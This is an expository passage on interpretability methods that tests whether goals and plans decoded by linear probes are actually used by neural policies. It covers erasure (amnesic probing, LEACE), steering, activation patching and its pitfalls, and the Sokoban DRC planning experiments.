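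Ablation can also miss information that the network uses when other units carry the same information. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites this redundancy as a reason to distrust experiments that remove one unit at a time. Average performance can also hide a unit's importance. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), removing one unit from a network that recognises 365 kinds of place reduced its overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but could greatly reduce its accuracy on one kind of place. An agent's average reward could hide its reliance on the target's location if the agent can solve most levels without using that location.

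### Goal codes in offline mazes

The study whose distance probes scored between 0.997 and 0.999 on every kind of goal input also tested whether better distance information helps an agent reach its goal. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* trained policies on fixed recordings of simulated robots in mazes, without further practice. A policy received the robot's state and a code for the goal. The most accurate code listed the length of the shortest path from each of 256 landmarks a_i to the goal g:

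φ(g) = [d(a_1, g), …, d(a_256, g)]

The researchers compared it with a learned approximation and with a random code, which assigned a fixed list of random numbers to each cell of the maze. The random code identified the goal but contained no distances. They trained new policies for each code. The table shows how often a simulated ant robot reached the goal in the large maze, using one of the study's two learning algorithms.

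| Goal input | Success |
|---|---|
| Raw goal, without a code | 15.7% |
| Learned distance code | 32.2% |
| Exact distances | 30.0% |
| Random numbers | 31.9% |

Policies trained with the learned code succeeded about twice as often as those given the raw goal, but the probe scores did not predict this difference.

Since probes could not distinguish the inputs, the researchers measured the quality of a code by a fixed formula. It estimates the distance from the robot's state s to the goal by choosing the best landmark to travel through:

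d̂(s, g) = min_i [d(a_i, s) + φ_i(g)]

They then added increasing amounts of noise to the exact code and measured the rank correlation between the resulting distances and the true ones. In one series, the noise affected only the most distant quarter of entries. At the strongest noise level, the correlation for distant goals fell from 1.00 to −0.41, so the code tended to rank them in reverse order. Success fell by 6.4 points with one learning algorithm and 5.1 with the other. Across all 16 corrupted versions, average success stayed within 7.6 points of the uncorrupted result, and every confidence interval for the difference included zero.

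These intervals were fairly wide. For example, the difference between random numbers and exact distances could plausibly be anywhere from −4.9 to +8.8 points. But the experiment could detect large effects. A random code for the robot's own position, instead of the goal's, gave a success rate 39.6 points higher.

The policies could still identify the goal, so the result doesn't show that they ignored it. The noise was fixed throughout training, so each goal kept its own recognisable code, much like the one-hot code for the cells of a board. A new policy could learn what to do for each code without using any distances. The study therefore shows that policies can do equally well without the distance structure. Testing whether an already trained policy uses the distances in its code would require altering the code without retraining the policy.

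The result also depended on the network that received the code. The policies above joined the state and the goal code into one input. With cross-attention, which lets the network select parts of the goal code based on the current state, success rose to 63.2% for exact distances but only 36.1% for the learned code. Both kinds of network received the better distance information, but only the one with cross-attention seems to have benefited from it.

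### Correct answers and wrong actions

Language-model agents can fail to act on facts they can report. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, gave 18 systems descriptions of situations in simulated households, customer service and other settings. They asked each system to choose the next action and, separately, to answer factual questions such as whether the last action had succeeded. In the six most accurate systems, 73% to 85% of wrong actions occurred in situations where the system had answered every factual question correctly.

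Those facts may not have been enough to choose the right action, so Li and colleagues generated situations in which they were. Some models answered every factual question correctly and always chose the right action when given only the facts. But their accuracy was 20 to 45 points lower when they had to choose an action based on the full history. Code that combined the models' own answers to the factual questions chose correctly 96% to 100% of the time.

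Answering a question about a fact is only a parallel to decoding a goal from activations, because a model may work out the fact when asked but not when choosing an action. *When Does Reward Teach State?* uses the term "planning gap" for the corresponding case, where a probe can decode the task's state but the agent earns little reward. However, low reward does not prove that the policy ignores the state, because the policy could be using it badly.

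### Is linear decodability evidence of use?

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of its inputs, w · h + b, which is also the first step of each unit in a typical layer. If a probe can decode the target's side, a single unit in the next layer could do the same. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) makes this argument about the brain, saying that linear decodability indicates that a downstream neuron with enough connections could read the information. According to *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024), this is one reason researchers often use only linear decoders. Harding also treats linearity as a plausible, though not certain, requirement for a probe that stands in for the network's own decoding.

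The argument shows that the network could easily use the goal, not that it does. In the two-unit agent, a unit with weights (1, 0) could read g, but the policy has no such unit. Kriegeskorte and Douglas themselves consider decoding results weak evidence about how a brain region works.

How much a successful probe should change our minds depends on how likely it would be to succeed if the policy did not use the goal. Suppose we initially consider use and non-use equally likely. If the target is visible, the probe might succeed with probability 0.99 if the policy uses it and 0.95 if it doesn't. Success then raises the probability of use from 50% to only 51%:

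0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95) ≈ 0.51

If the agent must compute or remember its goal, a probe might decode it with probability 0.9 when the policy uses the goal and 0.3 when it doesn't. Successful decoding would then raise the probability that the policy uses the goal from 50% to 75%. These numbers are invented, but they show why decoding a hidden goal is better evidence of use than decoding a visible one. Even a hidden goal can be in the activations for another reason, such as prediction in MERLIN.

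Comparing the probe's weights with those of the next layer does not settle the question either. A decoder can give a large weight to a unit that contains no information about the goal. For example, suppose that n is random noise and two activations are

h_1 = g + n

h_2 = n

If h_1 contains the goal g plus noise, and h_2 contains only that same noise, a probe can recover g exactly as h_1 − h_2. The probe gives h_2 a weight of −1 to cancel the noise in h_1. A policy that reads only h_2 would therefore get no information about the goal, even though h_2 is important to the probe.

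Experiments on language models suggest that a network may use one decodable property and ignore another. Belinkov describes a study in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for singular and plural to adjust a model's activations. The model then got better at matching verbs to their subjects, which suggests that it used the information. Elazar and colleagues instead removed properties such as parts of speech from a model's activations. Removing a property that a probe could decode accurately did not always do much harm to the model's performance.

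## How can one test whether the policy uses the decoded goal?

Researchers test whether a policy uses a goal that a probe can decode by changing the goal information inside the network and watching what the agent does. They can erase the information, push the activations along the probe's weight vector until the probe predicts a different goal, or copy in activations from an episode with another goal. Any of these edits can mislead, because behaviour may change even if the policy ignores the goal, or stay the same even if the policy relies on it.

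### Erasing the goal

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, erased linguistic properties from BERT's activations. The same procedure would work for an agent's goal:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
2. Remove the part of every activation vector that this probe reads.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until new probes do no better than always guessing the most common class.

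For a probe with a single weight vector p, the removal is

h' = h − (p · h / ‖p‖²) p

where ‖p‖² is p · p. If p = (3, 4) and h = (1, 0), then p · h is 3 and ‖p‖² is 25, so h' is (0.64, −0.48). The probe's output is now zero. One round is rarely enough, because other directions may carry the same information.

The network then finishes its computation with the changed activations. Elazar and colleagues did this at BERT's last layer and measured how often the model still predicted the words of a text correctly. BERT's accuracy was 94% before any erasure because the words were visible in the input.

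| Erased property | Probe accuracy | Most common class | Directions erased | Word accuracy afterwards | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could often tell from BERT's activations whether a word started a phrase, but erasing this information did not hurt BERT's performance. The last layer apparently does not need it, though an earlier layer may already have used it. Erasing part-of-speech information hurt performance far more than erasing random directions, which is good evidence that BERT used that information.

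The result for dependencies is less clear. The procedure removed 738 of 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random dimensions did almost as much damage. When the researchers hid the word that BERT had to predict, accuracy fell to 4.7% after either removal. They count dependencies among the properties that matter for BERT's predictions, but this second experiment gives no evidence for that.

*LEACE* (2023) gives a formula that erases a property in one step. The paper proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if the average activation vector is the same for every class. It then derives the smallest linear edit that makes the averages equal:

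h' = h − W⁺ P W (h − μ)

Here μ is the average of all activation vectors. The matrix W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the part that correlates with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that for a property with two values, such as the target's side, LEACE removes at most one direction of the rescaled activations. For 18 parts of speech in BERT, it removed 17 directions, while the repeated probes removed 360 and still left some of the information behind. The two methods also gave different answers about where BERT relies on parts of speech, since the damage was greatest at layer 11 with LEACE and at layer 6 with the repeated probes. The repeated probes removed so much that their effect is hard to attribute to parts of speech.

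Both methods erase only what a linear probe can read. Suppose one activation is 0 whenever the target is on the left, and −1 or +1 equally often when it is on the right. Its average is 0 in both cases, so LEACE leaves it unchanged. But a later layer with non-linear units could compute its absolute value, which reveals the target's side. The policy may therefore still be using the goal even if erasure doesn't change its behavior.

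### Pushing the activations towards another goal

Erasure shows only whether the agent gets worse without the information. Steering tests a more specific prediction. If editing the activations makes the probe predict a target in the lower left, the agent should go there.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used the smallest edit that raises a probe's output p · h to a chosen value α:

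h' = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − p · h)

The last factor is how far the output falls short of α. If the output is already at least α, h doesn't change. Otherwise the edit moves h along p, the direction in which the output rises fastest, and dividing by ‖p‖² makes the output equal exactly α.

If p = (3, 4), h = (1, 0) and α = 13, the output is 3, which is 10 short of α. The edit adds 10/25 of p, or (1.2, 1.6), which gives h' = (2.2, 1.6) and an output of 13. In their Sokoban study, Bush and colleagues used the simpler method of adding p itself. In this example, that gives (4, 4) and an output of 28. Adding p raises the output by 25 whatever the starting value, and it moves the activations by 5 units instead of 2.

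With several classes, raising one logit is not enough if another is still higher, so Taufeeque and colleagues also set the logits of the other classes to zero. They also had to tune α, because low values could fail to change the agent's behaviour and high values could make it act randomly. Any random direction used for comparison should get the same tuning, because trying many values of α makes it more likely that one works by luck.

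### Copying activations from another episode

Resampling does not require the researcher to choose α. The agent plays in two mazes, A and B, that differ only in the target's location, and the researcher replaces some of its activations in maze B with those from maze A. If these activations direct the agent to its target, then in maze B it should go to where the target is in maze A.

It is also possible to copy only the part of the activations that lies along one direction. For a direction v of length 1,

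h' = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v

If v is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, this is the steering edit with α taken from a real episode, except that it can also lower the output.

Copying whole activation vectors also copies everything else that differs between the episodes, including the agent's next move. The best pairs of mazes are therefore ones where the next move is the same, for example because both targets are beyond the same corridor. If a recurrent agent then walks down the corridor and turns towards the wrong target, the copied activations must have contained more than its next move.

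### Ruling out general damage

Almost any large change to an agent's activations can disrupt its behavior, so researchers compare the edit with an equally large one in a random direction. When they resample, replacing activations with ones from another episode, they can also try an episode with the same goal. If the agent still changes course, the goal is not the cause.

A random direction does not show how much other information a targeted edit destroys. *LEACE* erased part-of-speech information at every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B and measured the model's prediction loss in bits per byte of text. The loss was 0.69 both before erasure and after random erasure. It rose to 1.73 with the paper's own method, also called LEACE, and to 3.24 with an older method called SAL. Both methods stop linear probes from reading parts of speech, so the additional loss with SAL probably comes from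 removing other information. A researcher who had only SAL and the random control would have overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

Elazar and colleagues tested whether erasing a property from BERT's activations also removed other information. They added the erased labels back to the activations and retrained the part of the model that predicts words. Accuracy rose to 97% for parts of speech but only to 74% for dependencies, so erasing dependencies had removed something else as well.

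Probes for other properties can also measure the damage. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores an edit by its completeness C, which is how closely the probe's output for the edited property matches the intended one, and its selectivity S, which is how little the outputs for other properties change. (This is not Hewitt and Liang's measure of the same name.) The overall score is their harmonic mean:

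reliability = 2 C S / (C + S)

Doing nothing at all has perfect selectivity but low completeness, so it scores poorly. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026), which compares four editing methods in this way, computes selectivity as

S = 1 − TV / m

TV is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probe's probabilities, and m is the largest value TV could have had. For example, if an edit to the target's location also changes the output of a probe for the agent's quadrant from (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1), TV is 0.3 and m is 0.9, so S is 0.67. If the edit's completeness is 0.9, its reliability is 0.77.

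More powerful edits can be more complete, but *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that they may also cause more collateral damage, which makes it hard to attribute a change in behaviour to the targeted property.

The agent should also remain competent. Taking an efficient route to the new target while still avoiding obstacles is much better evidence of a changed goal than merely failing to reach the old target.

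### The next step and the final outcome

An edit may change an agent's next move without changing where it ends up, so researchers should also measure outcomes, such as which target the agent reaches.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, found that a probe can decode an answer that a language model does not end up choosing. Qwen3.5-4B reasoned in writing about puzzles with several possible answers, and it often named candidates that it later rejected. Just before the model first named one of these candidates, a probe identified that candidate in 97% of cases. A probe for the final answer was right in only 22%, close to the 19% expected from guessing.

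The researchers then replaced the model's layer-20 activations from just before it named one candidate, B. In the main test, they replaced them with those from just before it named another candidate, C, in the same text.

| Source of the new activations | Model names C next | Model names B next |
|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| Before a mention of C | 70.0% | 27.7% |
| Random position in the text | 8.6% | 52.4% |
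| Before another mention of B | 0.6% | 98.2% |
| Noise of equal size | 0.3% | 99.0% |

The swap usually changed which candidate the model named next, and the controls show that the effect depended on which candidate the new activations came from. But the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. If the researchers had measured only the next mention, they might have concluded that the swap changed the model's decision.

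Han and colleagues call the experiment exploratory, and they had not decided in advance how small an effect on the final answer would count as no effect. They also note that the swap's success is largely to be expected, because the activations just before a name must contain what the model needs to write that name. The model may have worked out its final answer elsewhere in the text.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, tested whether a single edit had a lasting effect. They studied a recurrent network that predicts the motion of two colliding objects. They changed its 192-dimensional hidden state once, along four directions, to give one object a different velocity. The network then had to predict the next 12 steps correctly for the new velocity, without further observations. Velocity edits passed this test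 and the comparisons with random edits and edits aimed at the wrong target, but edits to an object's position failed such comparisons. The network only makes predictions, but the same test would suit a recurrent agent.

### Edits that work for the wrong reason

The two-unit agent, whose policy follows the corridor's side c and ignores the target's side g, shows how an edit can mislead. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for the target's side using only mazes where g and c agree, and the probe's weights are p = (½, ½).

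In a maze with both the target and the corridor on the left, h is (−1, −1) and the probe's output is −1. Since ‖p‖² is ½, raising the output to 1 gives

h' = (−1, −1) + (1, 1) × 2 = (1, 1)

The agent now moves right because the edit changed c as well as g. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the policy uses the target's side.

Comparing the edit with edits in random directions would probably not expose this mistake. If the two units belonged to a layer of 256, a random edit of the same size would typically change c by only about 0.18, far too little to reverse the move. Erasure with LEACE would not expose it either, because in these mazes it would set both g and c to zero. Training the probe in all four situations avoids the mistake, because its weights are then (1, 0). The same edit then gives (1, −1), and the agent still moves left.

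Edits can also create activations that never occur in normal play. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate the danger with a network that has three hidden units and copies its input x to its output y:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 · h_1 + 2 · h_2 + 1 · h_3

The output ignores h_1, and h_2 is always zero in ordinary runs, so the output normally depends only on h_3. If we run the network with x = 1 but replace the activations' component along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the one from a run with x = 5, the activations become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 5, as if the input had changed. Copying h_1 or h_2 alone would have left the output at 1. In an agent, h_1 could encode a goal that a probe can decode but the policy ignores, and this edit would make the policy appear to use it.

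Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, where the right answer is "Mary". They found a direction in one layer that seemed to carry the order of the two names. Patching along it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but by only 13.5% when they left out the part of the direction that doesn't affect the rest of the network. Replacing all of the layer's activations slightly strengthened the preference. A direction in the residual stream, through which all information at a position must pass, kept most of its effect in the same tests. The researchers recommend looking for directions there and not relying on changes in the output alone.

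Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term "illusion" and regard such directions as facts about how the network works. They also argue that the test rejects sound directions. In the three-unit network, h_3 is clearly the right direction to patch, but when they left out the part of it that the output ignores, the output rose only to 1.8 instead of 5.

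Leaving out a part of the direction shortens it, and this objection depends on Wu and colleagues not having restored its length. With the length restored, as in Makelov and colleagues' experiments, the output is 5 again. But restoring the length also gives 5 for the misleading direction v, because the output of this small network depends on a single combination of hidden units. The example therefore can't show whether the test works.

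The GPT-2 results are more informative, although Wu and colleagues point out that the patch changed only 4.2% of the model's answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues consider a shift of about half the preference large for one component, because three such components together would change the answer.

A successful patch shows that the network can respond to the edited activations, but it doesn't show that the network does so in normal play. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that common interventions can push activations outside their usual range. This is harmless if later layers ignore the change, but it can also activate hidden pathways, and the paper offers no general way to tell the two apart. One obstacle, according to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), is that nobody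 knows which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason. Researchers can at least compare the edited activations with those from normal play. This comparison would have exposed the problem in the three-unit network, since h_2 is normally never 2.

### Edits that fail although the policy uses the goal

A network may store several copies of the goal. Suppose three units normally all encode the target's side, with 1 for right and −1 for left, and the policy moves right if g_1 + g_2 + g_3 is positive. When the target is on the right, changing one unit from 1 to −1 leaves the sum at 1, so the agent still moves right even though it uses all three. Networks can also have backup components that become active only when an edit disturbs the usual ones, as Makelov and colleagues mention.

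Later layers can restore what an edit removed. After Elazar and colleagues erased parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, new probes on later layers were only about 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. *LEACE* addresses this by erasing the property at every layer in turn, fitting each erasure to activations that the earlier ones have already changed.

An agent that can see its target gets the original information back with its next observation, so the researcher may have to repeat the edit at every step. In a recurrent agent, a single edit may also fade on its own. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) disturbed the hidden states of agents that had settled into a routine in mazes and video games, and the states soon returned to their usual cycle. They did not use probes, but an edit to a stored goal might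 fade in the same way.

The probe's weight vector can also be the wrong direction for an edit. Recall the two activations h_1 = g + n and h_2 = n, where n is noise and a probe with weights (1, −1) recovers the goal g. Suppose that the policy computes

s = h_1 + h_2 = g + 2n

It then follows g as long as the noise is small. But pushing the activations along (1, −1) raises h_1 and lowers h_2 by the same amount, so s doesn't change. It is better to push along the difference between the average activations for the two goals. If the noise averages zero, those averages are (1, 0) for g = 1 and (−1, 0) for g = −1, and adding their difference, (2, 0), raises s by 2. So when a probe decodes well but steers weakly, as some of Taufeeque and colleagues' probes did, the policy may not be using the information, or may be reading it along another direction.

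An edit can also have less effect if it is made in the wrong layer. Kobayashi and colleagues' steering modules, for example, worked less well late in the network. In BERT, erasing part-of-speech information with LEACE did the most damage at layer 11, although linear probes decoded that information best in earlier layers.

Finally, an edit may cover too few places. Wu and colleagues tried to change GPT-2's record of the name order by editing single attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information between positions. Editing any one head in the relevant layer never changed the answer. Editing the two most important heads together changed it in less than 20% of cases, compared with about 48% for editing a direction in the layer's combined attention output. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect a similar problem in their experiments, because they edited the activations at one square of the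 Sokoban board at a time, and those at other squares still conflicted with the edit.

Before treating a failed edit as evidence that the policy does not use the goal, researchers should check that the editing method works where it should. Han and colleagues also tried to steer their model with the gradient of their probe. As a check, they applied the same steering at the point where the model writes its final answer. It changed none of 400 answers, so they drew no conclusion from the steering experiment. With a maze agent, researchers could first edit the representation of something the agent almost certainly uses, such as whether there is a wall directly in front of it.

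## What happened when researchers edited the decoded plans of Sokoban agents?

Two research groups have edited decoded plans inside agents that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Both groups changed the routes of boxes by editing activations along a probe's weight vectors. Edits by Bush and colleagues nearly always changed the agent's own route, while those by Taufeeque and colleagues rarely did. A later analysis suggests that part of this difference came from the probe rather than the agent.

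### A plan made of arrows

Both groups studied a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a recurrent network that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Each of its three layers keeps a separate set of activations for every square of the board. Before each move, the network makes three passes, called ticks, through all three layers. It has no built-in game model or search algorithm. Bush and colleagues' agent learned from reward alone and solved 97.3% of unseen levels.

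The agent solved more of the harder levels when the researchers made it stand still for a few steps at the start. This suggests that it uses the extra time to plan, so Bush and colleagues looked for the plan in its activations.

For every square, the paper's 160-weight probes predicted the direction in which the next box will leave it and the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. Either label can also be NEVER. The table shows macro F1, averaged from the paper's scores for each class.

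| Label | Raw observation | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's direction | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Box's direction | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

Using a 3×3 patch instead of one square raised the observation baseline to 0.46 for the agent's direction and 0.52 for the box's. The probes on activations scored 0.88 to 0.90 and 0.94 to 0.95, respectively. The activations at a square therefore contain information about future routes that a linear probe can't get from the square's surroundings.

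The information seems to be organised by location on the board rather than by time. Bush and colleagues also trained probes on a whole layer to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 10,240 weights but only slightly outperformed the baseline. But the decoded directions, drawn as arrows on the board, mostly form connected paths from boxes to targets.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC for 2 billion steps, eight times as long. Their probe for box direction correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance.

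### More time, better plans

If the arrows are part of a plan the agent is still forming, they should improve with extra computation. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and probed its activations after each tick. Averaged over 1,000 episodes, macro F1 rose for both labels. In individual levels, the arrows grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often along several routes at once.

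The researchers also built levels with a box and a target at the far end of a corridor, and another box beside a target at its entrance. Pushing the nearer box straight onto its target blocks the corridor. When the corridor was 2 squares long, the agent solved at least half of these levels without extra time. To reach that rate, it had to stand still for two steps when the corridor was 10 squares long and three when it was 14. In the examples shown, the decoded path grew backwards from the far end. When it reached the entrance, the agent's plan changed to pushing the nearer box out of the way.

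Taufeeque and colleagues found that their agent sometimes gains time by walking in a circle without touching a box. At the start of these circles, the F1 of the decoded box plan was 51.1%, compared with 68.1% at similar points in other episodes. It then improved by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 in the other episodes. This comparison is weak evidence by itself, because a poor plan has more room to improve. But a second experiment suggests that the extra time mattered rather than the walking. When the researchers replaced each circle with an equal number of steps standing still, the agent then made the same moves as before for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

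### Forcing the longer route

To test whether the agent uses the arrows, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. In 200 levels, the agent had to walk to the area with the boxes and targets, and in another 200, it had to push a box to a target. Each set of 200 consisted of 25 handmade levels and their rotations and reflections. Without an edit, the agent took the short route.

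At every step, the researchers added the probe's vector for NEVER to the activations at squares on the short route. They also added the vector for the appropriate direction at the square where the long route starts, until the agent stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar length at the same squares.

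| Edited layer | Agent's route, probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe's vectors worked much better than random ones, and the agent could still finish the level. The edits also seem to have changed the agent's plan beyond its next move. In the examples shown, probes decoded all of a long route after four steps, although the researchers had added a direction at only one of its squares.

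The best layer for probing again differed from the best layer for editing. Probes decoded the box's direction most accurately from layer 2, but edits to the box's route worked best in layer 3.

The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often. Their success rate also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33 to 38 points across five random draws for the agent's route, so some random vectors must have worked in most levels. One likely reason is that the levels have only two routes, so any disturbance that keeps the agent off the short one may send it along the other.

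Bush and colleagues left out the NEVER vectors to test how much the edits depended on discouraging the short route. Both kinds of edit then worked less often, but the success rate fell far more for the agent's route than for the box's. They suggest that the agent plans its own path largely by avoiding certain squares. The high success rates for the agent's route are therefore better evidence that the agent uses the label NEVER than that it uses the four directions.

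Editing more squares along the long route helped when the edit was weak but hurt when it was strong, probably because many strong edits pushed the activations further outside their normal range.

Another experiment used edits to improve the agent's play. Bush and colleagues made 200 levels, each with a corridor that the agent could easily block. The agent solved none of these levels without extra time. The researchers then added the vector for stepping into the corridor, the vector for pushing the nearer box aside, or both. These edits let the agent solve levels that it otherwise failed.

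This is good evidence that the agent uses the decoded plans, because general damage is unlikely to make an agent solve a puzzle. It also resembles Harding's test for misrepresentation, in which correcting a wrong representation should improve performance. The best layer depended on the edit. In layer 2, the vector for the agent's step worked very well, while the vector for the box did no better than a random one. In layer 3, the vector for the box worked much better than the one for the agent.

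Bush and colleagues also followed the agent through the first 50 million steps of training. The arrows became easier to decode during the same period that the agent began to benefit from standing still. The timing fits their explanation but is weaker evidence than the edits, since many abilities improve together early in training.

### Decodability compared with effect

Taufeeque and colleagues tested their probes on a standard set of hard levels instead of handmade ones. Besides the directions of boxes and the agent, they decoded which box the agent would move next and which target would next receive a box. They edited the activations only at the square where the agent, box or target was, and measured how often the agent's action changed as intended.

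| Label | F1 | Average effect | Best case | Expected from three independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box's direction | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% | 87.0% |
| Agent's direction | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% | 19.8% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% | 15.6% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% | 13.2% |

The F1 scores are not comparable with those of Bush and colleagues, because Taufeeque and colleagues pooled the classes instead of averaging the scores for each class.

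The average effect is a flawed measure because some edits direct the agent to make a push that would leave the level unsolvable, such as pushing a box against a wall when its target is elsewhere. The agent tended not to make such pushes, even though it responded to other edits of the same kind. For the best-case measure, Taufeeque and colleagues therefore tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if the agent followed any of them without causing an obvious deadlock.

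However, three tries would raise the success rate even if deadlocks played no role. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)³

For the agent's direction, p is 0.071, so the formula gives 19.8%. The last column of the table gives the formula's result for every label, assuming three alternatives each time. These results are close to the measured best cases, so the best-case figures don't show that deadlocks caused most of the failures or that the three weaker probes are any more effective.

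Of the four labels, the next target is closest to what we usually mean by a goal, since it is where the agent is about to put a box. Its probe had the lowest F1, and editing it had the smallest effect, although the difference in effect between it and the next box is within the margin of error. Editing the box's direction, which describes a route rather than a destination, had more than ten times the effect of editing the next target.

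The agent may not store its choice of target separately from the route. If the arrows lead a box to one target, the choice is implicit in them. A probe at the target's square could then detect that a path ends there. Editing that square would leave the arrows on all other squares in place, so the box would still go to the same target. Taufeeque and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would explain why the target is partly decodable and almost impossible to change.

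Decodability also poorly predicted smaller differences in the effects of edits. The next box was slightly easier to decode than the agent's direction, but editing it had slightly less effect.

### Why the results for the agent's direction differ

Bush and colleagues changed the agent's route in at least 90% of levels, while Taufeeque and colleagues changed the agent's action as intended in 7.1% of cases. Their experiments differed in several ways that could explain the gap.

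In Bush and colleagues' levels, the agent had to walk some distance before it reached any boxes, whereas in the hard levels it often had a box to push, and the planned direction of the box then largely determined its move. When Taufeeque and colleagues built a simple level with two equally good routes, editing the agent's direction on the first step was enough to make it follow the route they chose.

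Bush and colleagues also edited more squares. They marked the whole short route as NEVER, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues edited one square, so the neighbouring squares still encoded the old route. When Bush and colleagues left out the NEVER vectors, their success rate fell sharply, which suggests that this difference mattered.

Repeating the edit may also have helped. Bush and colleagues repeated theirs at every step until it was no longer needed. In a nearly empty level, Taufeeque and colleagues used edits to send a box along a detour for four steps. The agent followed the detour until the edits stopped, then worked out a shorter route and took it.

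The two measures of success also differ. In a level with two routes, an intervention can succeed just by changing the agent's decision at the fork. Taufeeque and colleagues, by contrast, tested situations throughout an episode, including many in which the agent had no sensible alternative.

The two studies may even have used different labels. Taufeeque and colleagues say they used the same labels as Bush and colleagues, but they define the agent's direction as the one in which it leaves a square. Bush and colleagues used the direction from which it arrives, and found that the direction in which it leaves was harder to decode from a single square.

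Neither group varied all these factors one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown. The low 7.1% figure reflects a real limit of the single-square edit, but it is weak evidence that the agent ignores its planned direction.

### Finding the plan without a probe

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the same network's activations directly. Each of the three layers has 32 channels, and each channel has one activation for every square of the board. The researchers looked at all 96 channels and found 20 that record where boxes will go, 10 that record where the agent will go, and 29 that combine several directions. The paper calls these 59 channels path channels. For example, a high activation in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will be pushed to the right.

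Some path channels hold moves for roughly the next ten steps, and others hold later moves. This lets the network store two plans for one square. If one box will move right across the square and another will later move down across it, a long-term channel holds the later move until the first box has passed.

To test whether the agent relies on these channels, the researchers erased the information the channels carried over from the previous step. The network could still recompute their activations from the current observation and the other channels. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6% when they erased all 59 path channels, and by 10.5% when they erased the other 37 channels. It fell by 41.3% when they erased a random 37 of the path channels, so the larger number of path channels does not explain the difference.

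This shows that the path channels carry important information between steps, but not that each channel has the meaning the researchers gave it. They tested those meanings by changing the channels' activations to redirect the agent. They counted an attempt as successful if the agent took any of the alternative actions, so their results should be compared with the best-case figures for the probes.

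| What was edited | Channels | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Box's direction | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent's direction | 53.2% | 20.7% |
| Both directions | 88.1% | not reported |

The difference between editing the channels and editing with the probe was within the margin of error for the box's direction. For the agent's direction, editing the channels worked more than twice as often as editing with the probe. The comparison is imperfect because the probe results came from hard levels and the channel study mainly used medium ones. But a difference this large suggests that the agent uses information about its own direction that the probe's edit did not change effectively.

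Taufeeque and colleagues explain in the 2025 paper that the probes gave weight both to path channels and to channels that merely correlated with them. This made the probe's weight vector a poor direction for an edit, so the weak effect of editing along it did not show that the agent ignores its planned direction.

Even editing the channels succeeded only 53.2% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the test including cases where the agent was pushing a box. The channels for the agent's direction affect its move only when it is not pushing one.

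Another eight channels represent the agent's next action, and editing these succeeded in about 99% of cases. This result is less informative about goals because four of the channels feed almost directly into the network's output, so changing them is close to choosing the agent's move.

### How the network builds its paths

Taufeeque and colleagues also used the path channels to study how the plan forms. They found that some of the network's weights start short paths at boxes and targets. Other weights extend each path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. This supports Bush and colleagues' description of a search from both ends, which they based on watching the decoded arrows.

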